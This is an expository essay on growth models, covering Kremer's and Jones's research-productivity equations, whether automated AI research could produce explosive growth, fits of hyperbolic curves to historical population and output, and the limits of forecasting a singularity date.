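In this version, growth stops being hyperbolic because people get richer. No resource runs out, and Kremer contrasts this path with a slowdown caused by overpopulation and environmental collapse. Later growth depends on where fertility settles. Assuming each person's research stays as productive as before, technology grows exponentially if the population levels off. If the population instead keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of technology itself grows exponentially, as in Kurzweil's model.

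### Ideas that get harder to find

Research has not stayed as productive as before. The economist Charles Jones objected that Kremer's third step makes productivity accelerate whenever the population grows, whereas productivity growth was constant or falling in the decades after the Second World War. Jones's equation of 1995 allows for this. As Ord gives it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

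dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures returns to research labour. At λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 68 percent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Kremer's simple model has λ = 1 and β = 0.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. With β = 1, a rate of 2 percent falls to 1 percent after 50 years and to half a percent after 150. The rate holds steady only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Technology then grows at r = λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, where r is the returns to research. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research drives it but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers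 grows.

Kremer's model still fits the historical record when Jones's equation replaces its third step. Population growth is then proportional to p raised to the power λ − (1−α)β, and Kremer's estimates of that power ran from 0.9 to 1.4. Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated on its own, with population following. To match the record, each doubling of technology, A, would have had to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology did double after the war, but its growth rate did not rise that much.

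The best-known measurement of falling research productivity is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). They found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years, growing about 5 percent a year, to keep growth in income per person constant. They estimate that r is 0.32 for the whole economy.

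Kremer obtained a very different result, with λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which makes r equal to 2, by assuming that productivity grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent. Much of the difference arises because Kremer used population as the research input, while Bloom and colleagues used research effort, which grew several times faster. Estimates for AI also depend on how research input is measured.

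### Researchers made of software

Jones's equation has no blow-up date as long as the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. The loop returns if better technology creates more researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing hardware. A fixed stock of hardware C can then run CA researchers, so doubling A doubles the workforce. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

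dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = δC^λ.

This is the power-law equation with ε = λ − β. If r is above 1, ε is positive and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is below 1, growth slows even if AI replaces every researcher.

The software loop needs a higher r than Kremer's population loop for growth to accelerate. In a farming economy where land's share of output is a third, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, so r only has to be above one third. Doubling software efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, so r must be above 1. But raising new inventors takes about twenty years, while a company can deploy a better model within months. The time each loop takes limits acceleration, by Ord's generation-time argument.

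The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. In the working paper that GovAI summarised, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that capacity equals about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The 20 million figure could be ten times too high or too low.

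The equation describes an explosion in the amount of research labour more directly than an explosion in intelligence. Better software can also make each researcher more capable, and nobody knows how to convert such gains into an equivalent number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the conversion is proportional but call this "potentially questionable". They point out that gains in ability could be worth much more than the equation allows if a million mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius.

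### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth is superexponential but output stays finite at every date, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Automating all the work of making goods produces the first kind of acceleration. Machines then make more machines, and output is proportional to the stock of machines. Suppose a machine initially produces 0.4 times its own value each year, a quarter of output goes into new machines, 6 percent of machines wear out each year and technology improves by 2 percent a year. Output grows by 6 percent a year at first, by 16 percent after 35 years and by 36 percent after 70. The growth rate rises because technology improves, but technology improves at a constant rate that does not depend on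 how many machines are made.

Automating all research can produce the second kind, because technology then improves the machines that improve technology. In the example by Aghion and colleagues, λ is 1 and machines, K, replace researchers. The growth rate of A is K/A^β, and the growth rate of K is proportional to A/K, so their product is proportional to A^(1−β). Technology eventually grows faster than machines, so its growth rate exceeds the square root of that product. A therefore grows at least as fast as in the power-law equation with ε = (1−β)/2, and reaches infinity if β is below 1. With λ = 1, this is again the condition that r is above 1.

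Output can become infinite without complete automation. If people and machines can substitute for each other fairly easily, and machines do half the work in both production and research, this happens when β is below 1. Charles Jones has noted in the margin of the online copy that the last step of the printed proof is wrong, and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. The result depends on easy substitution. If every research task is essential and people must do some of them, those tasks hold back the rest and output does not become infinite.

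Growth can also explode when r is below 1 if output funds more research. Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^α, and that research spending rises with output. Growth then explodes if α + r is above 1. With the economy-wide estimate of r, 0.32, α needs to be above 0.68, the threshold Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reported in 2023. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that 0.32 describes an economy with a limited supply of researchers and would probably fall towards zero if AI made researchers abundant. It adds that increasing returns in one industry may not extend to the whole economy. For example, a pizzeria that gets better at making pizza as it grows will eventually run out of customers who want more.

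Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would robustly cause a dramatic rise in growth, whereas automating research alone might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of automation together. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated and does not show whether or when that will happen.

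### Estimates of the returns to research

For software alone, growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

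Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's speed takes five weeks. The growth rate on any hyperbola reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time to the blow-up date has passed, so this forecast is already close to the date when the equation gives infinite growth.

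The exponents λ and β are less certain than their ratio, r. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, quality grows r times as fast as effort, so we can estimate r from such data but not λ and β separately. The blow-up date, however, depends on ε, the difference between them. The table uses the same starting growth rate throughout, equivalent to a doubling time of 4.5 months.

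| λ | β | r | ε | Months to the blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 46 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | none |

The first row is also the strangest, because its λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Jones's reasoning about duplicated work requires λ to be 1 or less. One explanation is that something else was growing at the same time.

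Chan and colleagues identify computing power as the most likely source of upward bias in r. AI companies expanded their hardware enormously during the years that the estimates cover, and some inventions only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computation and small ones when it uses little. Crediting such gains to researchers makes the estimate of r too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes r too low. Counting published authors could bias r in either direction, depending on whether the count misses people in neighbouring fields and how fast their numbers grow.

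Past estimates also do not cover the conditions of an explosion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are. More researchers help only as far as the work can be divided into useful tasks that people or machines can do in parallel. If the benefit of extra researchers had a ceiling, Jones's equation would eventually behave as if their number were fixed, and growth would slow for any β above zero. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but it does not base this on unlimited extrapolation.

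### Experiments need hardware

Better software can increase the number of AI researchers without new hardware, but they must test their ideas, and large experiments need chips. If the estimated λ of 1.40 reflects researchers and experiments growing together, adding researchers alone would have a smaller effect. If each contributes half and hardware is fixed, λ falls to 0.70, r falls to 0.69 and growth slows after full automation. At β = 1.01, researchers would have to account for more than 72 percent of the combined effect for r to stay above 1.

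More efficient software may not solve this. It reduces the computing power needed both for experiments and for training the leading models, and companies use the freed hardware to train larger models. If experiments must grow with the leading models to stay informative, each one takes up the same share of the hardware as before. In that case, the limited data, which Chan and colleagues take from a study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers might get better at it. Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

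Estimates of β based on human researchers may also be too high for machines. Scientists need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors knew. Aghion and colleagues note that an AI system able to absorb far more of the existing knowledge might escape this burden, but easy discoveries would still run out.

### What AI companies measure

AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a 2025 workshop about such trends. Some observers see these trends as a sign that full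 automation is coming, and others see them as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Chan and colleagues describe earlier METR data as showing a doubling time of about seven months before 2024.

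A shorter doubling time is not enough to show that hyperbolic growth has begun, because r compares progress with the research effort behind it, and METR measures only the progress. Suppose the time horizon measured software quality perfectly, and both it and research effort grew steadily. Then r would be 2 if effort doubled every 7.2 months and 0.5 if it doubled every 1.8 months. Hardware has also grown, and AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. A model that can handle tasks twice as long also does not necessarily do the work of twice as many researchers.

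In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Li and colleagues caution that such usage figures are not estimates of effective research labour, of r or of ε.

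Benjamin Jones (2025) ties AI's effect on a research field to the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. OpenAI's completion rates are mainly evidence about the share of tasks. They show how far machines can replace researchers, which determines how close a company is to the condition L = CA, but not how much harder the next improvement will be to find once machines have taken over the research.

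Google DeepMind measured the outcome more directly. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported, it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company credited an above-trend result for one new model to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, so it is uncertain whether the evidence from even this one company points to a speed-up.

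Finding no speed-up would not show that r is below 1, because the feedback is weak whatever r is while people still do essential parts of the work. If coding took a third of research time, making it instantaneous would speed up research by only 50%. A real speed-up would not establish that r is above 1 either, since it could come from a one-time gain in productivity, with each later improvement arriving more slowly.

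Estimating r would require records of how companies divide their spending between human researchers, hardware for experiments and hardware for running AI researchers, and of the progress that followed. Economists could then try to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips. The companies hold most of this information, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report it to regulators and outside auditors.

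## Fitting accelerating curves to the historical record

Estimates of world population and output cover thousands of years, while AI companies' records of their own research cover only a few. Several researchers have fitted the population and output estimates with curves that reach infinity at a finite date. The most famous of the dates they predicted has passed.

### The population formula of 1960

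In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They argued that most animals compete for food, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with its environment and grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population, which gives the power-law equation.

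They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and chose the curve with the smallest squared errors:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population in year t. The exponent 0.99 is 1/ε, so ε is about 1.01 and the curve is almost the simplest hyperbola. Its typical error was about 7 percent. The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to Friday 13 November, but the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was evidently a joke.

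Under the formula, the population doubles in about half the time left before the blow-up date. In 1960, 67 years were left, so the next doubling should have taken about 34 years, but it took 39.

| Year | World population | Formula | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 4.0 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 2.5% |
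| 1999 | 6.0 billion | 6.6 billion | 3.6% |
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | 23 billion | 13% |

The real growth rate fell below the formula's long before the population did. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula's growth rate reached 2.1 percent only around 1980 and kept rising. But the real population had already grown larger than the formula predicted, so for decades the formula seemed to be working. In 1987, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the blow-up date. It fell behind soon afterwards. For November 2025, a year before the blow-up date, the formula gives 179 billion people.

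The growth slowed because people had fewer children, as Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking site, explained when the old prediction resurfaced. The formula also fails for the distant past, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

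### Later fits and their dates

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, to the economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output over the same period, and to share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index that extends back to 1790.

Many different curves fitted the data about equally well, so they chose the blow-up date in advance and checked whether the data then followed a hyperbola. For output, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 rather than estimating a date from the data, and all three worked satisfactorily. They also fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of output, which makes output itself rise faster than any hyperbola.

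When they let the computer choose the date, the smooth curve gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P 500. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, a pattern physicists have found near some other singularities. This cut the average error for population to about a quarter of its previous value. The best fit gave 2056 and the second best 2079. Refitting to eight versions of the population data gave their headline date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, although the version that ended in 1970 was inconsistent with that date. A more complicated oscillating curve gave 2053 for the Dow, after they discarded most candidate fits because the parameters fell outside the ranges they expected.

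Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that population, output and share prices pointed to about the same singularity date. The agreement is weak evidence because they had chosen the date for output themselves, and De Long had calculated the early output figures from population. The oscillating population curve has seven adjustable parameters, which is a lot for a short series. Their Dow curve also implied an index of 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020, but the Dow ended 2019 below 29,000.

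Other researchers have looked for the mechanism behind the curves. Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina built a "compact" model of the world economy from two quantities: population, N, and the surplus, S, which is output per person above subsistence. Population grows faster when the surplus is larger, and the surplus grows faster when there are more people to invent things:

dN/dt = aSN and dS/dt = bNS.

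Dividing the second equation by the first gives dS/dN = b/a, so the surplus per person, S, rises linearly with population. Once both have grown far beyond their starting values, the growth rate of population, aS, is close to bN, so population follows a hyperbola with ε = 1, as in Kremer's model. People also get richer, whereas in Kremer's simple version they stay at subsistence. The total surplus, SN, quadruples each time the population doubles. In a fuller version of the model, a larger surplus also spreads literacy, which slows population growth so that it no longer follows the hyperbola.

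The model treats humanity as a single system in which inventions spread. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* defends this assumption by arguing that technologies from the Middle East reached East Asia in the third millennium BC and that by the end of the first millennium BC the great majority of people lived within one connected "World System".

In *Human wealth evolution*, Sibani and Rasmussen (2020) fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity to GDP per person. They tentatively interpreted the fluctuations around the curve as society's responses to discoveries, wars and epidemics.

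### Roodman's random histories

A shock to the economy changes its later growth. A plague that kills inventors, for example, delays later inventions and the growth they would have produced. Most of these fits leave this out and treat history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) includes it in a model of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. At each moment the growth rate is sY^ε + δ plus a random shock, where Y is output and s, ε and δ are constants. Each shock changes Y and therefore all later growth.

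The data run from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people lived on roughly 400 dollars a year each, to 2019, when world output was 73.6 trillion dollars (at 1990 prices). Roodman's preferred estimate of ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

Roodman used the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BC. Output becomes infinite before 3000 BC in one simulation and is still finite in AD 5000 in others, and the median date at which it becomes infinite is 1527. Simulations that start from actual output in 2019 vary much less, with a median date of 2047 and a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinity avoidable, but he estimated the chance of avoiding it at about 1 in 10^69.

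That probability holds only if the model is correct, and its errors show that it is missing something. The errors should be independent of one another, but output exceeded the model's predictions by growing margins in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen steadily relative to them since 1960. Fitting the model only to the data before each date produces the same pattern, so the Industrial Revolution looks like more than a random fluctuation around one long trend.

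The date also depends on the data.

| Data | Fitted by | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Population, AD 0–1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| Population, 0–1998, smooth curve | Johansen and Sornette | 2078 |
| Population, 0–1998, with oscillations | Johansen and Sornette | 2052 |
| Population, 10,000 BC–2019 | Roodman | 2175 |
| Output, 10,000 BC–2019 | Roodman | 2047 |
| Output, 1 million BC–2019, every ten years after 1950 | Roodman | 2041 |
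| Output, 1 million BC–2019, every year after 1950 | Roodman | 2060 |

The methods differ, but the projected singularity dates for population move later as the data include more of the recent slowdown. For output per person, the model fails, with the median simulated path reaching infinity by 6600 BC.

### A hyperbola or a few exponentials

Historians usually describe the past as a few long eras separated by revolutions. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, formalized this description by modeling world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. In this model, a fast-growing activity starts out too small to notice, eventually overtakes the rest of the economy and then determines the overall growth rate.

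Hanson fitted both kinds of curve to the same 54 estimates of output, from 2 million BC to the present. Four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. The exponentials double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson identifies the slowest with hunting, the next with farming and the fastest with industry. The 58-year exponential has no obvious meaning and seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

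It is easy to see why the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart. Take the hyperbola 10,000/τ, where τ is the number of years left before t*, and compare it with this sum:

2.55e^(−0.000086τ) + 23e^(−0.001τ) + 230e^(−0.01τ) + 2,300e^(−0.1τ).

The four terms double about every 8,000, 700, 70 and 7 years.

| Years before t* | Hyperbola | Four exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.8 |
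| 1,000 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 500 | 20 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 108 |
| 50 | 200 | 179 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,330 |
| 0 | no value | 2,560 |
| 10 years after | no value | 6,530 |

For 9,990 years, the hyperbola and the sum of exponentials never differ by more than 12 percent. In the last decade the hyperbola shoots up, while the sum settles into growth of about 10 percent a year. The hyperbola 1/τ, where τ is the time left until the singularity, is exactly the sum of exponentials of every possible growth rate, so a few well-spaced ones come close to it.

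A difference of 12 percent is too small to detect in ancient data. Roodman treats population estimates as uncertain by 75 percent either way in AD 1, 25 percent in 1700 and 5 percent in 1900. Hanson's exponentials fit much better than the hyperbola, but they had eight adjustable parameters compared with the hyperbola's three. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, argues that a model with so many more parameters should fit much better even if it is wrong.

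Hanson prefers a version with three exponentials and adjustable transitions between them. In that version, industry doubles every 6.3 years and becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020. The economy has not followed this projection so far, since world output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

The exponential reading does not rule out an explosion. Hanson calculates that if the next transition resembles earlier ones, the economy could move within a century to a doubling time of a few weeks, or of days in a later version of the paper. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* adds that the change should take less than five years. Roodman notes that an endless series of ever faster exponentials would also reach a singularity.

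### How much the early figures can tell us

Nobody measured world output for most of history, so De Long estimated early output per person from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. De Long also added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such adjustment for earlier centuries. This uneven adjustment makes modern growth look faster compared with the past.

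Roodman rejected both steps, but still had to fill gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person falls slightly after the Black Death in Roodman's series, whereas historians think it rose in Europe because workers had become scarce. Early output figures calculated from population cannot provide independent evidence that output accelerated.

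The population figures are weak too. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a single transition around that time explains the data at least as well.

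A small calculation shows how much can depend on one population estimate. Kremer puts world population in AD 1 at 170 million, while Johansen and Sornette use 300 million. Suppose the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and 600 million in 1600.

| Population in AD 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Annual growth, AD 1–1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.079% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.043% |

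With the lower figure, growth roughly doubles after AD 1. With the higher one, it does not change at all.

Roodman tested the effect of errors by raising or lowering the ancient figures, changing the earliest ones most, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this shifted neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it did not test the case in the table, where one important date is wrong and the ones around it are right.

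Garfinkel also looked at radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to past population because more people leave more remains. The dates seem to show bursts of growth that began at different times in different regions. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that these data are nearly useless for choosing between the two readings, and Christiano trusts them even less. Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly unreliable, but growth clearly sped up between 1500 and 1900, and he argues that three exponentials fit this better-documented period badly.

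In a reply posted under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether ε equals 1, although any ε above zero gives a blow-up date. The objection is correct, but Garfinkel's regression on population before 1700 gave a range for ε of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero. Those data are compatible with both exponential and slow hyperbolic growth. Roodman agrees that the acceleration may have come in episodes, but says nobody has yet found a simple equation that produces them.

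### Lists of milestones

Some writers measure acceleration by the gaps between major events instead of by population or output. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the events converge on a date. Roodman recounts that François Meyer tried this in 1947 with turning points in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is about 40 percent as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2190.

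Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) combined fifteen lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, in one chart. Theodore Modis had earlier condensed several lists into 28 milestones and concluded that they fit an S-shaped curve, on which change eventually slows. The physicist Alexander Panov listed major upheavals in the history of life and humanity and found that the interval between them shrank by a factor of about 2.7 each time, so that the sequence converges around 2004.

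The choice of events can create the appearance of acceleration. Suppose that one important event happened every century for the last 6,400 years, with no acceleration. A historian who knows recent times better might list the events of 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. Each gap is then half the one before, and the dates converge on the year in which the historian is writing. A historian who chose events in the same way a century later would find the same pattern, but the dates would converge on that later year.

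The fitted curve also depends on how events are grouped. People often count the telephone, radio and television as three milestones but the invention of farming as one, although farming took thousands of years to develop and arose separately in several regions. Combining fifteen lists reduces the effect of individual authors' quirks, but it cannot remove a shared preference for recent events.

Kurzweil's type of chart plots the gap after each event against how long ago the event happened, with each step along either axis representing a tenfold change. The gap can never be longer than the time since the event, so every point must lie on or below a diagonal line. As a result, almost any list of events will look like an orderly trend on a chart that covers billions of years.

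Johansen and Sornette cite a list of 14 economic crises by Nottale, Chaline and Grou as independent support for their own date. The crises run from 6500 BC to 1975 and converge on 2080, give or take 30 years, and the fit is highly statistically significant. The test shows that the listed dates follow a pattern, but not that they are a fair sample of crises. The list has one entry for the whole Neolithic and four for Great Britain between 1775 and 1935. The pattern also fades where the dates are most reliable. The last four gaps are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, whereas the fitted pattern would have shortened them from 55 years to 24.

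A fairer test would fix the rule for choosing events before looking at their dates. Counts of US patents and Swedish innovations come closer to this, and both have grown roughly exponentially.

### Acceleration, then slowing

Doubling times show the long-run change without a fitted curve. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano uses De Long's estimates, without the adjustment for better goods, to list how long world output took to double. The first doubling after AD 0 took 1,000 years. The next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and the last ended in 1975.

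On average, each doubling of output took 55 percent as long as the one before. If this had continued, all the remaining doublings would have taken 18 years in total, and output would have become infinite in about 1993. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

The acceleration of growth between 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century is well established. Growth before 1500 was far slower than it is today, but the data cannot show whether it rose gradually, jumped a few times or stayed nearly constant for thousands of years. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, and output growth has not accelerated since the 1970s.

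The slowdown also weakens the case for Roodman's date. If we ignore random shocks, an ε of 0.55 and a blow-up in 2047 imply that output was growing by 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had grown by only about 3.6 percent a year since 2000. Starting from that rate, the same ε gives a date around 2069, assuming growth immediately starts to accelerate again.

Roodman thinks the slowdown could be a pause lasting a century or so, because earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention. Income per person in the United States, however, has grown steadily at 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Part of the acceleration in world output therefore came from population growth and from poorer countries catching up, and neither can speed up growth indefinitely. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* considers it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent slowdown is the better guide to the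 future. World output has doubled about fifteen times since 10,000 BC, and only about the last two doublings came during the slowdown.

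## Whether a singularity could be forecast or steered

The fitted blow-up dates for world population and output differ by up to 150 years. Some of the disagreement may come from fitting hyperbolas to growth that was never hyperbolic. Even if growth did follow the power-law equation with ε above zero, forecasters would face random delays and uncertain constants, and anyone trying to change the outcome would have less and less time to act.

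### A range of dates

In the random model of Li and colleagues, improvements to AI software arrive faster as its level, A, rises. In the simplest version, each improvement raises A by the same percentage, and the average wait for the next one is proportional to A^(−ε). The blow-up date is the sum of infinitely many random waits, so the model gives a probability distribution instead of a single date.

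The table uses ε = 0.39 and a starting growth rate equivalent to a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

When improvements are small, doubling the level takes many of them, and their random delays average out. When each improvement doubles the level, the first four waits make up two-thirds of the average total, so one long early wait can postpone the date by many months. Improvements of unequal size widen the range further for the same average. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, because the modeller freely chooses the size of an improvement and nothing in the data directly corresponds to it.

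### Why the forecast does not sharpen

As the blow-up approaches, the range of possible dates narrows in months but not as a percentage of the time left. In the third row of the table, the average time left at the start is 19.0 months, and the range runs from about half to 1.7 times that average. After nine doublings, the average is 1.67 months and the range is 0.85 to 2.80 months, which is about the same in proportion to the average.

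Each improvement shortens all later waits by the same factor, so the remaining process is a faster copy of the whole, with the same proportions. The next wait always has a random length that averages 24 percent of the average time left.

A calendar date is therefore a poor trigger for action. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing before the blow-up. If each improvement doubles the level, the government must start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so it is already too late for a 95 percent chance.

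These results assume that the forecaster knows ε. In practice ε is uncertain, and small values strongly affect the average time to blow-up because that time is inversely proportional to ε. Li and colleagues show that if ε may lie anywhere near zero, the average is infinite, even if we know that ε is positive and a blow-up is certain.

One illustrative calculation uses a distribution for r, the returns to research, that matches one of the published ranges, 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, there is a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to blow-up is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The median is a more useful summary than the average, though it depends on the assumed distribution.

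Johansen and Sornette tried to make their predicted dates more precise by fitting oscillations that speed up as the blow-up approaches. Li and colleagues' model also has such oscillations in the average pace of improvements, but they are about three parts in a quadrillion when each improvement doubles the level. They reach 11 percent only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast. Seeing them also requires measuring time backwards from the blow-up, which a forecaster cannot do.

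### How many improvements reveal acceleration

Before forecasting a date, an observer has to know that growth is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues consider an observer who records the waits between improvements and, after a fixed number of them, decides whether the pace has been constant or rising. If the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either case, the number of improvements needed is approximately

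n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε ln(1 + h).

Here h is the size of each improvement, z is 1.645 for a 5 percent error, and ℓ is how much each improvement raises the pace of the next. With ε = 0.39 and improvements of 10 percent, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372. The first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29. After 29 improvements the level has risen about 16-fold, since 1.1^29 is 15.9. An exact calculation gives 30 improvements and a 17-fold gain.

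The observer needs this many because each improvement raises the pace by less than 4 percent, while about half of the random waits are either shorter than half the average or longer than double it. The evidence still builds up quickly, because the pace departs further from its starting value with every improvement and the information in each wait grows with the square of that departure. Adding up the squares gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³, so the n needed for detection is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If each improvement has an eighth of the effect on the pace, the observer needs four times as many, and so detects the acceleration after half as much of it has occurred.

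| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Gain in level by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) |

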